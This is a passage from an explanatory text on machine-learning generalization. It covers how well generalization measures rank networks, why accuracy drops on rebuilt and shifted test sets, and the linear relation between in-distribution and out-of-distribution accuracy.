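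### Ranking networks instead of bounding their error

A bound that is a thousand times too large could still rank networks correctly by their generalization gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well 40 measures do this. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width), which gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. Including repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

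Their basic score is Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} - \text{pairs ranked wrongly}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

where a pair counts as correct if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. A measure can earn a good $\tau$ without being of much use. In this experiment, one that captured only the network's depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting, computed $\tau$ within each such group, and averaged the results over all groups and then over the seven settings. On this controlled score, called $\Psi$, the depth-only measure gets 0.11.

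| Measure | Only dropout varies | Only depth varies | Overall $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 0 | −0.91 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.83 | 0.53 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Inverse margin | −0.59 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes, scaled to weight size | −0.22 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
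| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The spectral-norm bound ranked networks less accurately than guessing, partly because more dropout shrank the gap but increased the norms. Sharpness did best when the size of each weight's perturbation depended on the size of the weight. Its $\Psi$ of 0.52 corresponds to ranking about 76% of pairs correctly, slightly better than ranking by the true gaps with a random error of about two points added to each.

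These tests favoured the measures in one respect, because Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network at nearly the same low training loss. Almost every network classified over 99% of its training images correctly, so ranking the networks by gap was almost the same as ranking them by test error.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that even the controlled score is an average. If a theory predicts the effect of depth correctly in nine cases and gets it backwards in the tenth, the average hides which case it got wrong. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, trained ten networks for each, and counted how often a measure ranked two networks wrongly. They also discarded comparisons in which the difference in gap was within the noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

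Each of the 24 measures tested was wrong every time on at least one pair of configurations. That is a severe standard, since one failure among many pairs is enough, but the failures followed patterns. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. One PAC-Bayes measure worked when depth increased from three to four but failed completely from four to five. Products of layer norms sometimes rose with more data in small, shallow networks, much as Nagarajan and Kolter had found for norm-based bounds.

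A more basic weakness of norms, and of any measure that depends on the size of the weights, is that they can grow without any change in test error. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles their norm but changes none of its predictions. Zhang and Louis prove a related result for deep networks with normalization layers. An ordinary training schedule and one with an exponentially growing learning rate can produce the same predictions at every step, even though the weights differ enormously in size.

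Ordinary changes to training can have similar effects. The path norm was among the better measures in the table, with a positive correlation for all seven settings. Zhang and Louis measured the path norm of ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST as the training set grew from 100 images to 50,000. Under SGD with momentum, a common optimizer, it started near 100,000 and fell steadily. Under Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and went both down and up. With Adam's learning rate cut to a tenth, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely differed between the three. In a separate test, the same change in learning rate reversed the path norm's trend as the share of wrong training labels increased.

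Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to a change of optimizer, since different optimizers can learn different functions, but only if the change affects the network's predictions. They also kept training their networks after every example had been fitted, when weights can grow without changing the predictions. Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed loss, which may partly explain why the path norm did better in their study. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to training settings, but its values were nearly identical on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors were far apart.

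### Choosing a model for shifted data

Measures would be most valuable where held-out data from the training distribution are a poor guide. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions of the test images. They asked which measures predicted the total gap, training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images. Sharpness measures were fairly consistent across clean and altered images. Some others, such as gradient-based measures, were weak on clean images but useful on altered ones. Measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy had a $\Psi$ of 0.36 on corrupted images for one architecture and less than 0.1 for the other two. Correlations were generally weaker for the across-distribution gap, which leaves out training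 accuracy.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets. They scored each pick by its regret, which is 0 for the network with the smallest total gap in the set and 1 for the one with the largest. The best sharpness measure had an average regret of 0.132, against 0.178 for accuracy on clean validation images and 0.394 for a random choice. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap (0.084 to 0.188 and 0.111 to 0.255), so the sharpness measure's advantage over validation accuracy is uncertain.

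Nakai and colleagues warn that a network with a minimal total gap may be less accurate on the altered images. Like the within-distribution gap, the total gap can be small, and the regret therefore low, because the network does worse on its training images.

Their main comparison leaves little room for this, because it includes only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. A misclassified image has a loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so these networks misclassify at most about 1.4% of their training images. But they did not fix the threshold in advance, and some of the comparisons between families of measures change without it.

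Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, scored the chosen networks by their error on the shifted data. Their biological tasks were to predict two properties of drug molecules, the fitness of variants of two proteins, and the response of cancer cells to unfamiliar drugs. For each task, they trained a pool of 48 small networks with different learning rates, weight decay, dropout, widths and depths, then applied every selection method to that pool. They repeated this 20 or 30 times with new pools. On the molecular tasks, the networks were weaker than the best published ones, partly because every method was limited to the same simple candidates.

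Their main measure, which they call the proxy, is roughly the average squared activation of a network's hidden units on training data:

$$\text{proxy} = \max_{B}\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\|A_{l,B}\|_F^2}{|B|\,w_l}.$$

$A_{l,B}$ holds the outputs of layer $l$ on a batch $B$, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, $w_l$ is the layer's width and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The formula is motivated by a bound on the curvature of the loss, but the bound covers only the last layer and does not guarantee that the proxy ranks networks by curvature.

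Nagarsekar and colleagues expected the proxy to help most where validation data failed. The rank correlation between validation loss and loss on the shifted data varied widely by task. It was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks, 0.19 on the drug-response task, and 0.01 (Amylase) and −0.10 (Hydrophobic Core) on the two protein tasks.

The table gives the four comparisons planned as the main test. The first column of numbers is the proxy's rank correlation with the total gap, after adjusting for learning rate, width and depth and excluding networks with mostly inactive units. The other two columns give the median change in squared error on the shifted data, compared with choosing by validation loss alone, so negative numbers are improvements.

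| Task | Correlation with gap | Choosing by proxy | Choosing by validation and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat solubility, new molecular structures | 0.23 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Intestinal absorption, new molecular structures | 0.16 | −0.019 | 0 |
| Amylase | 0.56 | −1.39 | −0.39 |
| Hydrophobic Core | −0.30 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

The proxy correlated positively with the gap on six of the eight versions of the tasks, including all five molecular ones. Amylase was the only task where choosing by the proxy alone was significantly better than choosing by validation. Adding the proxy to validation gave small but statistically significant improvements on three tasks and significantly worsened results on Hydrophobic Core, the task with the least reliable validation.

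Nagarsekar and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data instead of to a common loss, so the networks' training errors differed. This is one reason the correlation does not carry over to selection.

The proxy was also misleading on Hydrophobic Core, where networks trained on protein variants with below-median fitness and then had to predict the fitness of better ones. The best candidate typically had twice the learning rate and four times the width of the one selected by validation. Among networks with one fixed architecture, sharper ones did better on the new variants, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between sharpness and error, so selecting for flat minima would have favored worse networks.

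### The collapsed networks on Amylase

On Amylase, choosing networks by the proxy beat choosing them by validation in all 20 repetitions and reduced the median squared error from about 2.5 to 1.145. But in the typical network chosen this way, 99.8% of the hidden units gave zero on every training input examined. Such a network predicts practically the same fitness for every protein, and always predicting the training average also gives an error of 1.145. In 14 of the 20 repetitions, the predictions were exactly constant, so the network could not rank variants, which is what a protein engineer would use it for.

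A network with inactive units has a proxy near zero, so a rule that picks the lowest proxy will pick collapsed networks wherever they exist. Curvature has the same defect. Collapsed networks looked like good choices on Amylase because the shift was so severe that hardly any working network in the pools did better than predicting the training average. On Hydrophobic Core, predicting the average gave an error of 29.8, worse than any selection method, and selecting by the proxy never picked a constant network.

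Nagarsekar and colleagues repeated the comparison without the networks in which more than half the units were inactive. The improvement on Amylase shrank from 1.39 to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant, while adding the proxy still worsened results on Hydrophobic Core. Removing only the constant networks was not enough, because using the proxy then selected nearly constant ones. They decided to repeat the comparison after seeing the Amylase result, so they treat it as a diagnosis and report the original analysis as the main one.

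The proxy may still be somewhat informative. In a further experiment, Nagarsekar and colleagues moved the validation data into the training set and chose networks either by training error alone or by the sum of their ranks on training error and on the proxy. The second rule accounts for both parts of the error on shifted data, the training error and the total gap. It gave a lower median error on all four tasks they tried. The median fell from 0.543 to 0.507 on fat solubility but only from 22.87 to 22.84 on Hydrophobic Core, and they did not test whether any of these differences exceeded chance.

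## Finding the causes of a drop on new data

When a network does worse on a new test set than on the old one, the across-distribution gap measures the size of the drop but not its cause. The new examples may be harder, or the difference may be due to chance. The old score may also have been too high because researchers chose the network based on its score on that test set.

### Three possible causes

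Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into one term for each cause. Let $T$ be the old test set, drawn from $P$, and $U$ the new one, drawn from $Q$. Then

$$\hat R_U(f) - \hat R_T(f) = \underbrace{\big[R_P(f) - \hat R_T(f)\big]}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}} + \underbrace{\big[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big]}_{\text{distribution change}} + \underbrace{\big[\hat R_U(f) - R_Q(f)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

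Adaptive overfitting means fitting a test set indirectly, by choosing models according to their scores on it. If nobody had used $T$ to choose the network, the first term would be ordinary sampling error. The second term is the real difference in difficulty between the two distributions for this network. The third is chance alone, because the new test set did not exist when researchers trained the network. (Recht and colleagues call the third term the "generalization gap", yet another use of the phrase.)

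We can measure only the left-hand side. But with 10,000 new images, the 95% interval extends at most one point either way, so chance can't explain a ten-point drop. We need more than one network to tell the first two terms apart.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018 researchers had been comparing networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and many had tuned their networks directly on those images. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each dataset by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

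The researchers took the new CIFAR-10 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had supplied the originals. Its labels are much finer than CIFAR-10's ten classes, which helps to keep the new images similar to the old, according to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). Two of the researchers, both graduate students, took the role of the original student labellers and produced a test set of 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs uploaded to the website Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then picked out the photographs that showed a given class, which gave a test set of 10,000 images. The researchers kept both sets small in case the original teams had already used up the easy pictures.

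Every network did worse on the new images, by about 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in percent for some of the models, including two older methods (random features and Fisher vectors) that are not deep networks.

| Model | Dataset | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
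| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | ImageNet | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones. The best model stayed first, and most models moved by at most two places.

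This is evidence against adaptive overfitting as the main cause. Later networks came after more years of tuning on the same test images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, these more accurate networks should have lost the most. They tended to lose less, with each extra point on the old test set matched by slightly more than one extra point on the new one for ImageNet and by 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues point out that this argument can't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount, because that would change neither the ranking nor the trend.

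They found direct evidence for distribution change by varying how they chose the images. At least ten workers judged each candidate photograph, and its selection frequency is the share who picked it as an example of its class. The original ImageNet images averaged 0.71. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower on a new test set with a similar average, 0.73, but only 3.2 points lower on a second set with an average of 0.85. A third set used the most frequently selected images in each class, which averaged 0.93. Accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, so the across-distribution gap was negative. All three sets came from the same candidate photographs, and the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images by hand, so the choice among correctly labelled images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points.

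The first set matched the original images in selection frequency, which strongly predicts accuracy, yet it produced nearly the whole drop.

### Noisy ratings and harder images

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the match was worse than it looked. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select an image. The candidate photographs from Flickr were less clear on average than ImageNet's, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. So a high rating was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet image with the same rating.

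A simple model in the paper shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, with mean 0.5, and those of ImageNet a Beta(3, 2) distribution, with mean 0.6. If seven of ten workers select an image, its expected true frequency is $9/14 \approx 0.64$ for a candidate and $10/15 \approx 0.67$ for an ImageNet image. When $n$ workers judge each image, the supposedly matched set turns out to be a mixture,

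$$\frac{n}{n+4}\,\text{ImageNet} + \frac{4}{n+4}\,\text{unfiltered candidates}.$$

With ten workers, 29% of the mixture has the frequencies of unfiltered candidates, and with 40 workers 9% still does.

The original ratings cannot reveal this bias, because the researchers used them to make the two sets agree. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. The ImageNet images now averaged 85.2% and the new test images 80.7%, whereas in the original ratings the new test images had averaged two points higher. Stricter screening of workers had raised both averages, which made the comparison with the old ratings less direct. But the original data also suggested a bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original ratings per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise in the ratings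 were causing it.

They then estimated what the drop would have been if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by their 40 ratings reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 ratings are noisy, which leaves some bias, and a standard correction for it brought the drop to 4.6. A statistical model of the noise gave 3.6 ± 1.5. By this last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points arose because the new images were less clear than the old ones. The other 3.6 could be due to adaptive overfitting or some further difference between the images, and the data don't show which. Part of it may also be leftover bias, since the model doesn't account for some workers selecting images more readily than others.

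The correction weakens one piece of evidence against adaptive overfitting. Better ImageNet networks no longer clearly lose less accuracy on the new images than worse ones do, since each percentage point gained on the old images goes with a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new. But about all of the gain still carries over to the new images, and heavy adaptive overfitting would have reduced it.

### How far repeated testing inflates a score

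When networks are picked by noisy scores, luck partly explains the highest scores, just as it partly explains the highest ratings when photographs are picked by noisy ratings. Suppose 30 networks all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their mistakes independently. On average, the best of the 30 will score about 90.6% on a test of 10,000 items and almost 96% on a test of 100.

Someone who deliberately exploits the scores can overfit a test set far more. On a test of 10,000 yes-or-no items, the best of 1,000 sheets of random answers will score about 51.6%. If someone reverses every sheet that scored below 50% and then takes the majority answer of all 1,000 on each item, the result will score about 60% on this test set and 50% on any other. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that relatively few queries can, in principle, overfit a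 test set substantially, and that something must prevent this in practice. As its title suggests, a large number of classes is one protection. Recht and colleagues mention another, which is that researchers test only networks that fit the training data well, and such networks may be too similar for chance to affect their scores very differently.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner test of adaptive overfitting than rebuilt datasets do. It randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for all the items without knowing which part each item is in. They see their public scores during the competition and their private scores only at the end. Because the split is random, a difference between the two scores can reflect adaptive overfitting and chance, but not a change in distribution. *Preserving Statistical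 Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited such comparisons as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) analysed 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little sign of overfitting to the public scores in the four largest of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, one of which had 35,247 submissions. In these four, private accuracy rose in step with public accuracy. Among the top tenth of submissions, the two scores differed noticeably in two of the four competitions, by about one percentage point, and in one of those two the private score was higher.

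Five of the 34 competitions had much larger differences, but all five had a design flaw. One had a non-random split, three had a public or private test set of at most 209 items, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as reasonable protection. They don't claim that adaptive overfitting was absent. In many competitions the scores differed by more than chance would predict, especially for the top submissions, but with test sets this large even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

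These networks and competitions all date from 2019 or earlier. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly tested the effect of choosing a model by its test score, using 36,000 trained models on five image and language tasks. In each run they trained 30 models, each with a random combination of settings such as the learning rate and the random seed. They compared the model that scored best on a validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the reported accuracy significantly on all five tasks, but the effect was often small compared with the variation between random splits of the data. In many cases both methods picked the same model.

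Rankings barely changed when every architecture was tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing such results with each other is reasonable, but comparing them with results from models tuned on validation data is unfair. They also cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of a set of drug-property leaderboards. Trying thirty random combinations is also a milder form of test-set reuse than making thousands of submissions that respond to earlier scores.

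Repeated use can also make a validation set less reliable. A hyperparameter search that keeps improving its validation score may end with settings that do worse on new data than settings it had already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no sign of this in about 60% of searches. These experiments don't address test items leaking into the training data, which is a separate problem.

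### What to compare an OOD score with

If adaptive overfitting and chance are both small, what remains is distribution change. But part of that may be a loss that no model could have avoided. Write $R_P^*$ and $R_Q^*$ for the risks of the Bayes classifiers, the best possible ones, on the two distributions. Then

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \big[R_Q^* - R_P^*\big] + \big[(R_Q(f) - R_Q^*) - (R_P(f) - R_P^*)\big].$$

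The first bracket does not depend on the network. If 10% of labels are unpredictable under $P$ and 25% under $Q$, even the best possible classifier has a gap of 15 points, and no training method can close it. To find out how much of a drop is avoidable, you need to know what a good model could score on the new data.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, proposes several reference scores. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a similar collection for data recorded over time, restates three of them. All three are compared with the same out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is the score of a model trained on the training distribution and tested on the new one.

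- The train-to-train reference is the same model's score on the training distribution. Subtracting it gives the across-distribution gap.
- The test-to-test reference is the score on the new distribution of a model trained on that distribution.
- The mixed-to-test reference is the score on the new distribution of a model trained on a mixture of both.

In the WOODS dataset Spurious-Fourier, accuracy on new data depends heavily on which of two features a model uses. Each example is an artificial signal with one low and one high frequency, and the task is to assign it to one of two classes. The high frequency predicts the correct class 75% of the time in every group of signals. The low frequency predicts it 80% of the time in one group, 90% in a second and only 10% in a third. A model trained on the first two groups learns to use the low frequency, which gives 85% accuracy on those groups but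 only 10% on the third.

| Comparison | Training groups | Test groups | Best accuracy | Gap to the OOD score of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | 80%, 90% | 80%, 90% | 85% | 75 points |
| Test-to-test | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Mixed-to-test | all three | 10% | 75% | 65 points |

The test-to-test model scores 90% by learning to predict the opposite of what the low frequency indicates, so it would do very badly on the other two groups. The mixed model can't rely on the low frequency in either direction, because that frequency is right only 60% of the time over all three groups. It uses the high frequency instead and scores 75% on every group. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues therefore treat 65 points of the 75-point gap as attainable and the other 10 as unattainable. Their trained models came close to these figures, with 74.5% for the mixed model and 9.8% for the OOD score.

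"Attainable" means only that one rule could reach 75% on all the groups. A training method may not find that rule without seeing the third group. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tried nine methods, most of them designed for changed distributions. When they chose among the trained models by validation accuracy on the first two groups, all nine methods scored about 10% on the third. When they chose by accuracy on the third group itself, the best method reached 63.7%.

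The same calculation is useful on real data. Another WOODS dataset, HHAR, contains motion recordings from five kinds of phone and watch, and the task is to recognize activities such as walking and cycling. Models trained on the other four devices scored 62.2% on the Samsung Gear watch. A model trained on all five scored 80.6% on the Gear and averaged 96.5% on the other four. Adding Gear recordings to the training data therefore recovers 18 of the 34 points between 62.2% and 96.5%. The other 16 points may remain because the watch gives poorer signals. But the Gear supplied only 370 of the 13,674 recordings, and the model trained on all five devices might have done better with more of them. A mixed-to-test score is an estimate of what is achievable, and it can be too low when the new data is a small share of the training set.

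A trivial predictor makes a useful reference at the other end, as always predicting the training average did on the Amylase task.

### Splitting a drop by the kind of example

A reference score shows how much of a drop is avoidable but not how to avoid it. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced a method called DISDE that divides distribution change into three parts, each of which suggests a different remedy. The new data may contain more examples of a kind that appeared in training but on which the model performs poorly. The relation between inputs and labels may have changed, or the new data may contain examples of a kind that was rare or missing in training.

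One can only check whether the relation has changed on inputs that occur in both distributions. DISDE therefore uses a third distribution of inputs, $S$, that favours inputs common to both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of input $x$ under $P$ and $Q$, the density of $S$ is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ when the label follows $P$ or $Q$. The drop is then

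$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{hard but familiar}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar}}.$$

An invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. A model predicts whether people have jobs, and its error depends only on their age group.

| Age group | Share of $P$ | Share of $Q$ | Share of $S$ | Error under $P$ | Error under $Q$ |
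|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under | 90% | 30% | 72% | 10% | 10% |
| Over 25 | 10% | 70% | 28% | 30% | 40% |

The error is 12% on $P$ and 31% on $Q$, a 19-point drop in accuracy. With the age mix of $S$, the error is 15.6% under the old relation and 18.4% under the new one. So 3.6 points of the drop come from hard but familiar examples, 2.8 from the changed relation and 12.6 from unfamiliar examples. The gain from fixing a cause can differ from these figures. Undoing the change in the relation would lower the error on $Q$ by 7 points rather than 2.8, because older people make up 70% of $Q$ but only 28% of $S$, where the 2.8 was calculated. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between hard and unfamiliar examples is somewhat arbitrary, though in their experiments other reasonable choices of $S$ led to similar conclusions.

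The densities are unknown for real data, so DISDE trains a second classifier to predict from the inputs alone whether an example came from $P$ or $Q$. If the two samples are equally large, each example from $P$ is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from $Q$, and each example from $Q$ by the estimated probability that it came from $P$. Examples that could have come from either distribution count most. Weighted averages of the model's losses then estimate the two expectations over $S$. The method needs only enough labelled examples from $Q$ to evaluate a model, not to train one.

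In one case, Cai and colleagues trained a model on US census data from West Virginia to predict whether people were employed. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a changed relation, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of employment in the two states. The researchers had deliberately caused this change by leaving out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. When they added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An analyst who did not already know about the missing variable would have had to guess it, because DISDE detects a changed relation but does not identify the cause.

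In two other cases, the training data differed from the general population in age. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under scored 66% on the general population, and DISDE attributed most of the drop to unfamiliar examples. Training on people of all ages raised the score to 73%. In the second case, the training data covered all ages but had too many young people, and the term for hard but familiar examples was larger. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

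### The Ben-David bound

Researchers often have no labels from the new distribution, only inputs. The best-known theoretical result for this situation is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For two labels and any classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac12 d(P, Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{g \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_P(g) + R_Q(g)\big].$$

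The middle term, $\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ in how often two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. It depends only on inputs, so one can estimate it without labels. The joint error, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error on $P$ and $Q$ combined that a single classifier can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $g$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The classifier $h$ can be wrong on $Q$ only where $g$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h)$ is at most $R_Q(g)$ plus their rate of disagreement on $Q$. That rate is at most $\tfrac12 d(P,Q)$ higher than their rate of disagreement on $P$. They can disagree on $P$ only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_P(h) + R_P(g)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

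A large joint error means that some loss is unavoidable. By definition, no classifier in the class has a total error on $P$ and $Q$ below $\lambda$, so one with error $\varepsilon$ on $P$ must have an error of at least $\lambda - \varepsilon$ on $Q$. In Spurious-Fourier, let $P$ be the two training groups together, $Q$ the third group, and $\mathcal{H}$ all rules based on the two frequencies, and assume that the frequencies are wrong independently. The best single rule follows the high frequency and is wrong 25% of the time on both distributions, so $\lambda = 0.5$. Any rule with a training error of 15% must then be wrong on at least 35% of the third group. If each distribution could have its own rule, the total error would be only $0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25$, so half of the joint error is noise that no rule can remove, and the rest comes from using one rule for both.

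The bound is much less helpful for choosing a classifier. The two frequencies indicate the same class in 67.5% of training signals and 30% of signals in the third group, so the middle term is 0.375. For the rule that follows the low frequency, the bound is $0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5$, or 102.5%, and the actual error is 90%. For the rule that follows the high frequency, the bound is 112.5% and the actual error is 25%. Both bounds exceed 100%, so they place no limit on the error. The bound is also lower for the worse rule, because the training-distribution error is the only term that differs between classifiers.

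Nobody can measure $\lambda$ without labels from $Q$, so some methods try to reduce only the middle term. One of them, DANN, trains a network to compute internal features that look alike on both distributions, but the joint error of classifiers built on those features can still grow. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to DANN on satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and new ones from 2016 onwards. Compared with ordinary training, DANN lost less accuracy to changes in the distribution of the features but much more to changes in the relation between features and labels, and it was no more accurate on the new images.

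## How accuracy on the training distribution relates to accuracy under shift

When researchers test many models on both the training distribution and a changed one, accuracy on the first often closely predicts accuracy on the second, even if the two accuracies differ by many percentage points. This is far more regular than the Ben-David bound requires, since the bound allows a model's error on new data to lie almost anywhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* and tested how widely it holds.

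### The line on a probit scale

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each model they measured OOD accuracy and in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. They then applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ to both, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The transform turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%. On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line:

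$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

The table shows how well the line fit for some pairs of datasets. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
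| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, photos from wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, photos from wildlife cameras | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

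Ordinary changes to training moved models along the line relating accuracy on the training distribution to accuracy under shift, but not off it. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularization and optimizer, stopped training at different points, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports the slopes and offsets of several such lines for neural networks. For CIFAR-10.1, the slope is 0.842 and the offset is −0.216. On this line, an extra point of ID accuracy corresponds to about 1.6 points of OOD accuracy at 95% ID accuracy, but only 0.9 at 70%. The 1.6 is close to the 1.7 that Recht and colleagues found for mostly accurate CIFAR-10 models. All four lines the paper lists for CIFAR-10 networks pass close to chance, with an ID accuracy of 10% corresponding to an OOD accuracy between 9.7% and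 10.3%. So models start at chance on both distributions, and their transformed accuracy then grows more slowly on the new one.

A simple two-class problem shows how such a line can arise. Inputs have $d$ coordinates and follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$, and the probit transform recovers the ratio inside the brackets. Suppose the shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. Then

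$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|}.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and all linear classifiers lie close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Miller and colleagues stress that $\Delta$ must be independent of the models. An adversary who knows $\theta$ could choose a $\Delta$ that points against it, and a shift that happens to reverse a feature the models rely on would have a similar effect.

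### Where the line breaks down

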